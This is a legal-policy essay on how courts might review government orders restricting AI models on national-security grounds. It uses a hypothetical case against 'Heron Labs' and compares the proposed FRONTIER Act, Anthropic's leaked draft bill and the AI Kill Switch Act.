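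*Milestone Crossed* (Goodman, 2026) reported that the number of lawsuits challenging the administration's policies passed 1,000 in November 2026. Challengers had won at least temporary relief in 66 percent of the cases with a ruling, though Goodman cautioned that this partly reflects which cases people choose to bring. The government also chooses which cases to take to the Supreme Court. Its lawyers have an incentive to go there only when they expect to win, according to Harvard law professor Richard Re, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Reigns Supreme in High Court Emergency Docket Decisions*.

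A small but more relevant set of cases involves offshore wind farms. On December 22, 2025, the Interior Department halted construction of five projects, citing new classified threats. Within six weeks, all five developers had won injunctions, from four judges in total, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Five for Five* (2026). The environmental group NRDC, which supports wind power, notes in *Courts Blow Back the Trump Administration's Offshore Wind Freeze* that the judges could read the classified report and did not find that it justified the halts.

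The threats may still have been real. Judge Royce Lamberth ruled that citing new classified information did not explain why the government had to "entirely stop work" on one offshore wind project (E&E News' *Trump receives 5th straight loss in offshore wind fight*). The turbines might have caused a real problem that officials could have solved with less disruption. The rulings were also preliminary.

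Officials have clearly misled judges in some cases, but they have also become easier to catch, so these cases may not mean that officials have become less truthful. Just Security's *What the Presumption of Regularity's Erosion Means for Challenges to Executive Action* points out that senior officials, including the president, now often state their real reasons in public while agencies give bland technical ones. An earlier administration with the same motives might have kept quiet about them.

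### Has the government earned deference?

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that courts should defer broadly during emergencies. They reasoned that officials will make mistakes, but judges know less and will make mistakes too, so closer review may not improve results. Their argument is about the average case, so a single disaster such as the internment of Japanese Americans cannot refute it. But it depends on judges being unable to tell which claims are bad. The judges in *Korematsu* might have been able to tell if government lawyers had shown them what the FBI and the FCC had found.

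Chesney would make deference to the government's facts depend on whether officials are better placed than a judge to get those facts right. This fits the record better. The army had an advantage in judging where Japan might attack, but none in interpreting radio signals that the FCC had already investigated. However, a judge may have to rely on the government to find out who knows best. In the Heron case, the judge could at least ask whether another agency had disagreed with the Commerce Department.

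In *The Constitutional Foundation for Fact Deference in National Security Cases*, Turner (2009) replied to Chesney that deference also rests on the Constitution. If the Constitution gives the president the decision, a poor record is a reason for voters to replace him, not for judges to take over. But the argument is a weaker reason to accept a false statement of fact in a lawsuit, since courts ordinarily decide what happened.

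Other scholars have called for closer review. In *A Hard Look or a Blind Eye* (2005), Jonathan Masur argued that courts should examine the military's factual claims much as they examine those of other agencies. Deborah Pearlstein questioned whether the executive's speed and secrecy lead to better decisions. She used research on how organizations handle dangerous work to argue that outside checks can prevent mistakes. The internment supports her point, because the War Department's secrecy kept a correction from reaching the people who needed it.

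The case for deferring to expertise also depends on the experts still being in government and being consulted. McCord (2025), a former acting head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, wrote that the time for such deference was over, at least under the current administration, because it had fired experienced intelligence professionals or revoked their clearances for political reasons. This is a reason to ask who prepared a particular assessment, but it does not show that the assessment is wrong, since many career experts remain.

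Vermeule still defends broad deference. Chief Justice Roberts warned against judicial "naiveté" in the census case, and in the Lisa Cook case he repeated that warning about a president's own reasons. Vermeule complained of the Court's "rather casual endorsement of pretext review" of a president, according to Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court's Rejection of the “Presumption of Regularity”*. Vermeule's worry is reasonable, because opponents can accuse any president of bad faith, and a judge who dislikes the president may be quick to agree.

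Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* (2026) proposes that courts defer when officials make an operational judgment, such as whether to use Claude in a weapons system, but look for pretext when officials use a security power to punish someone. Some decisions fit both descriptions, however. When the Pentagon stops its contractors from using Claude, it protects its own systems and also costs Anthropic business.

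Even a good record would not prove that courts should defer more. Officials may have made careful claims because they expected a judge to check them. McPherson (2026) notes in *The Limits of Deference* that courts have worried about officials citing national security to avoid serious review. If judges became more trusting, officials would have less reason to be careful, and the claims could get worse.

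## Could judicial review stop arbitrary AI restrictions without judges rating the threat?

Judges could stop many arbitrary restrictions on AI without deciding how dangerous a model is, because such restrictions often have faults that judges can find by reading a statute or an agency's file. They could not stop a mistaken order that officials had prepared carefully and applied evenly. The result also depends on which law officials use, and two proposals circulating in Congress would change that law in opposite directions.

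### A harsher order for Heron Labs

Suppose the Commerce Department replaces its ban on foreign users with an order to withdraw Heron Labs' model from every customer by midnight. In a one-page letter, the secretary warns that the model could help attackers break into critical systems and cites a classified assessment. The department lets Plover AI, a rival, keep selling a model that is about as good at hacking.

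Heron sues the next morning and asks the judge to suspend the order while the case continues. Irreparable harm should be the easiest factor to show from *Winter*, the sonar case, since the APA gives Heron no damages for lost sales. Axios reported that in Anthropic's case, the Pentagon argued there was no such harm because the posts by Trump and Hegseth had no legal standing. The Commerce Department could hardly argue that about a formal order.

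The judge comes closest to rating the threat when she weighs the two sides' interests. The government's lawyers will say that an attack on the power grid would be far worse than anything that could happen to Heron, and she is in no position to call this exaggerated. But she can accept their estimate and still ask how much of the danger the order removes, since an attacker who loses access to Heron's model could open an account with Plover the same day.

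Heron would improve its chances by offering to keep the hacking functions switched off for now. The judge might then let existing customers, such as the Canadian hospital, use the rest of the model. A more cautious judge might refuse on the grounds that harm to national security could be permanent, as the Fifth Circuit reasoned about the gun files. She could still set an early date for a final hearing and order the government to file its assessment within a week.

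The government files the assessment, and the judge reads it alone. Specialists at the National Security Agency tested both models on the same replica of a power company's network. Heron's model broke in nine times out of twenty and Plover's seven times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The specialists recommended that both companies strengthen their safeguards, and none suggested withdrawing either model.

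The judge can see that the secretary's order conflicts with his own experts' advice without knowing how likely an attack is, and that conflict is a ground for setting the order aside under the APA. DJI's comparison of itself with Volkswagen and Nissan failed, which suggests that Heron's complaint about Plover would be weaker if the specialists had tested only Heron's model.

Heron's lawyers cannot read the assessment, but they can give the judge a list of things to look for, such as whether it covers other models and what it recommends. If they also want the secretary's emails, they will normally have to make a strong showing of bad faith before the court lets them look beyond the agency's file.

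### How the case would end

If the secretary relied on the Export Control Reform Act, Heron could not use the APA, so the conflict with the assessment would not be enough to win. Heron would have an unusually good ultra vires claim, because the Act covers what goes abroad or to foreigners, not the sale of a model to a bank in Ohio. But it would still have to identify a clear prohibition that the secretary violated. A shrewder secretary would avoid that claim by restricting only foreigners, as Lutnick did in June, and leaving Heron to switch the model off for everyone.

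Heron could also argue that singling it out violated its constitutional right to equal treatment. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded rights over a 33-foot strip of a homeowner's land before connecting her to the water supply, but demanded only 15 feet from other owners. The Supreme Court let her sue without showing that she belonged to a disfavored group, but a plaintiff like her must show that the difference in treatment had no rational basis. The secretary could probably defeat Heron's claim by saying that he had started with the model that scored highest.

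A claim that the order restricts speech could lead the judge to ask for evidence that the order would reduce the danger, as the Sixth Circuit did in *Junger*. Plover's model would then be relevant even under the export law. The speech claim is stronger when the order covers American users, who have a right to receive information.

Evidence of retaliation could change the case more. Suppose Heron's chief executive had criticized the administration before Congress eight days before the letter, and an official had texted a colleague that Heron needed to learn a lesson. The comparison with Plover would then make it harder for the government to show that it would have issued the same order anyway, because Plover's executives had said nothing and its model had stayed on sale. Judges can still disagree about what such evidence shows, as they did about why Hegseth had excluded Claude.

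| Power used | On the basic facts | With a speech claim | With strong evidence of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls, foreigners only | Government probably wins, though it may owe Heron better notice | Uncertain | Heron could well win |
| Export controls, all customers | Uncertain; Heron has a serious ultra vires claim | Heron's case improves | Heron could well win |
| IEEPA order from the Commerce Department, all customers | Heron probably wins, because the order covers purely American sales and the department has not explained why it spared Plover | The protection for informational materials may also help | Heron probably wins |
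| President's own order, all customers | Depends on whether a statute authorizes it | Heron's case improves | Heron could well win, as Anthropic did in California |

### Six checks and what they miss

The most traditional check is whether the statute covers the danger that officials describe. This can stop an official from using a law about one problem to deal with another. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) criticized the June order on this ground, because it applied laws about transferring technology to the mere use of a model. But the check doesn't prevent abuse of a broad power. If Congress let the secretary restrict any software that threatened national security, a judge could interpret the law correctly and find nothing wrong with an order the secretary issued out of spite.

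When officials give a company notice and unclassified reasons, the company can point out honest mistakes, such as a test of the wrong version of a model. The officials also commit to a reason before they hear the company's answer. In R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer warned that companies would delay new models if they faced unexplained orders. But officials can give fair notice and clear reasons for a foolish decision, and the reasons themselves may be bad.

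A judge can also compare what officials say with what they do. If the secretary really thinks Heron's model could shut down power networks, he would probably warn the power companies and stop his own staff from using it. This check catches contrived reasons, like the one in the census case. It is less useful against mixed motives or officials who keep their motives to themselves. It can also mislead, because a department may keep using a product it distrusts until it finds a replacement.

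A court can detect favoritism by comparing Heron's treatment with Plover's. The digital rights group EFF thought that officials had repeatedly singled out Anthropic while otherwise loosening the rules on AI. The comparison does not help when a developer is so far ahead that no other company is comparable, or when officials treat every company equally badly. The secretary could also correct the inconsistency by withdrawing Plover's model too, which would not help Heron and would leave the public with one fewer model.

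Judges can catch blanket bans by asking whether officials considered narrower measures. In Heron's case, this question would reveal that the department never explained why it did not just order the hacking functions switched off. But officials can satisfy this test by listing several alternatives and dismissing each in a sentence. If the judge then asks whether those sentences are convincing, she comes close to deciding what level of risk is acceptable.

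The last check is whether the order expires unless officials renew it. This matters more for AI than for most products because rivals catch up quickly. A judge usually cannot add an expiry date that Congress left out, but she can order officials to report back by a set date. Renewal can also become routine. An emergency under IEEPA lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one over Iran every year for more than four decades.

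Heron's order fails most of these checks. But if the secretary had acted under a law that clearly allowed it, heard from both companies, explained why milder measures would not work, and withdrawn both models for 90 days, the order would have passed them all, even if neither model was dangerous. A judge could then have corrected the error only by disagreeing with him about the danger.

### Do these checks really leave the threat to officials?

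Critics can object that the checks still require judges to assess the threat indirectly. Whether there was time for notice depends on how soon an attack might come. Whether two models are alike depends on which abilities matter, and whether a software lock is good enough depends on how bad it would be if the lock failed.

A judge can often rely on the officials' own judgments instead of rating the threat herself. If they used a hacking test to assess danger, she can hold them to it when they restrict one model but not another with nearly the same score, even if she doesn't think the test was a good one. This works less well for narrower measures, as the disagreement between Lin and Katsas showed. A judge who is frightened by a threat will probably accept a weaker explanation, so these checks reduce her influence over the result but don't remove it.

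Another objection is that officials will learn to write better records. The travel ban is a good example. Courts blocked the first version in 2017 and much of the second, but the Supreme Court upheld the third, which followed the agencies' worldwide review. The president's critics thought his lawyers had found a better justification for the same policy, but the policy had also changed. Officials at first applied the ban to permanent residents of the United States, and later versions exempted them.

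A more thorough record can therefore reflect a better decision, but sometimes only the record has improved. Producing a false record is hard because the secretary needs specialists who will sign it and colleagues who won't mention the real reason in an email, though he can find such people. Requiring written reasons before the order takes effect makes it harder, since officials acting on a grudge often announce their decisions hastily.

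Delay is a more serious worry. Suppose that each day a truly dangerous model stays on sale brings a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 billion attack, and that withdrawing any model costs its maker and customers $1 million a day. Waiting ten days for a hearing before withdrawing a dangerous model would save $10 million but cost the public an expected $100 million. But if only one order in ten concerns a truly dangerous model, ten orders lasting ten days each would cost $100 million and prevent an expected $100 million of harm.

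So acting first makes sense if at least a tenth of the orders are sound, and larger disasters would lower that threshold. Nobody knows what share of orders is actually sound. But a court can apply all six checks after an order takes effect. In practice, the more important question is how long a company must wait for a judge to review the order, and Congress is better placed than a judge to decide that.

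Finally, a court may strike down a correct decision because officials followed a bad process. It could overturn the restriction on Heron's model because the secretary had not discussed alternatives, even if the model really could black out a city.

Courts can offer a partial remedy by leaving an agency's flawed decision in force while the agency tries again to justify it, as the D.C. Circuit did with Hesai's listing. Since *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), that court has weighed how serious the agency's error is against the disruption that canceling the decision would cause. But a company can then win its case and still stay off the market, which gives officials little reason to hurry. A firm deadline for the new explanation would help.

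### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main AI safety bill before Congress. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons (including cyber weapons), committing a cyberattack or serious crime largely on its own, or escaping control.

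The sponsors define "imminent" as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, so the disaster itself apparently does not have to be near. A model that might help someone cause a blackout in three years could arguably qualify today.

The secretary could issue a provisional order first. He would have to notify the developer and offer it a chance to fix the problem, unless he explained in writing why the danger was too urgent for that. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would need a written finding that gave the facts and main reasons, and it would last 90 days. The secretary could renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. Each order would also have to state the conditions for lifting it.

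These rules would cover several of the six checks, some only partly. The secretary could limit an order to particular users or functions, but could also impose a full suspension even if a simple fix was available. He would not have to compare a model with its rivals. The bill excludes dangers from information available elsewhere, unless the other source is also a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). The exclusion therefore would not help Heron if Plover's model gave the same answers, although Heron could still argue unequal treatment under the APA test.

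A developer could ask for a hearing within ten days of a provisional order, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. He would carry the burden of showing that adequate evidence supported the order, and would have to give the developer "all information" he had relied on. The hearing provision contains no exception for classified evidence, so Heron could ask for the full assessment, though the government would almost certainly resist. The secretary could choose the officer who runs the hearing, which is a weakness if Heron complains that the secretary has a grudge.

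No court could review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one. Then only the federal trial court in Washington could hear the case, and it would apply the arbitrary-and-capricious test. Even if Heron asked for a hearing on the first day, it might be off the market for a month before it could reach a judge. The secretary could also let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, so an order as short as the June restriction on Fable 5 could escape review entirely.

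The sponsors made an exception for claims that the emergency power itself, or the secretary's authority under the act, is unconstitutional. They did not clearly preserve an early challenge by a company that says a particular order punished it for its speech. That omission could be a problem under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court held that a film censor must promptly go to court and prove that a film is unprotected, and that any ban before then must be brief. If a model's code or answers count as protected speech, 45 days without court review may be too long.

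The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office calls this emergency power the exclusive means of restricting a frontier model "on imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds." The limit would bind the president too, and a developer could sue over an order issued on those grounds under any other law. Officials could avoid the limit by stating other grounds. Lutnick, for example, might not have had to call his stated concern about foreign military intelligence an imminent catastrophe. The bill could therefore give officials more freedom to act against lesser dangers than against the greatest ones, unless courts examined whether the stated reason was the real one.

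### The draft from Anthropic

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would require a similar level of harm, but the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department could block a model only by going to a federal judge and proving its case.

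Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

A judge applying this draft would have to rate the threat herself, deciding whether Heron's model posed an imminent risk of a disaster on that scale, not just whether the secretary's forecast was reasonable. Heron could keep selling its model until she ruled, and the government would lose if the evidence was too uncertain to persuade her. The draft would guard well against arbitrary orders, but it would give little protection from a danger that officials can see but cannot yet prove.

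| | Export control letter, as in June 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposes the restriction | Commerce secretary | Commerce secretary | Federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Does it take effect before a judge rules? | Yes | Yes | No |
| When the company can reach a judge | At once, but with few claims | After a final order, with a narrow exception | Before any restriction |
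| What the judge decides | Whether officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded their powers | Whether the order is arbitrary, capricious or unlawful | Whether the danger is real and great enough |
| Expiry | None required | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | Depends on the court's order |

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry." One of his objections was that it would require the judge to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. This may matter less than he feared, since a judge who had found an imminent risk to more than 50 people would weigh that risk without being told to. But lawyers could still argue that Congress mentioned only the harm of blocking because it wanted judges to lean against blocking.

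Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the court requirement in a statement reprinted in Mowshowitz's (2026) *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that the bar must not be so high that the power goes unused when it is needed. He compared it to existing procedures for urgent workplace and chemical dangers.

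Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replied that a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo, so the government should take a dangerous model down first and argue later. He pointed out that the workplace safety law already lets a court issue a temporary order without notifying the employer. He agreed that officials might abuse such a power, and thought the June restriction had been a terrible, ad hoc way to use one. He wanted a formal procedure that a company could quickly challenge in court. The FRONTIER Act includes a formal procedure but makes the company wait for the court.

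It is unclear how much protection Anthropic's draft would give. Stanciuc reports that it would bar every other agency and official from suspending a model, but Cimino said it would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. If Cimino is right, a commerce secretary who did not want to face a judge could send another letter like the one in June.

Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because the law would apply to it and officials had already restricted its products twice that year. Hashim thought the draft was clearly the work of a company focused on protecting itself from a capricious government. That interest is a reason to read the draft's terms carefully, but a company that has been through such a dispute may also know where existing protections fail. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of the draft that would override state laws, and said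 it was open to discussing the court standard.

Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the secretary suspend a model immediately for, say, ten days. The order would then lapse unless he had gone to court and shown that his evidence supported it. The judge could use the APA test, so she would not have to estimate the danger herself. This would come closer than 45 days without review to what *Freedman* requires, and it would answer most of Mowshowitz's objection about delay. The government would have to prepare its case quickly, which could be difficult if the evidence was technical or came from a foreign intelligence service.

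A third proposal would tie government intervention to an event instead of a forecast. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in July. The bill would let the secretary of homeland security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office.

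According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the secretary could use these emergency powers after a "covered incident." The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, the secretary would have five days to answer, and the company could seek court review within 60 days. It is usually easier for a judge to check whether an incident has happened than whether one is coming. But officials could not use a power that requires an incident if they had just learned that a new model could break into electrical grids and wanted to act before anyone tried it.

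None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September, with new language on keeping models contained. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
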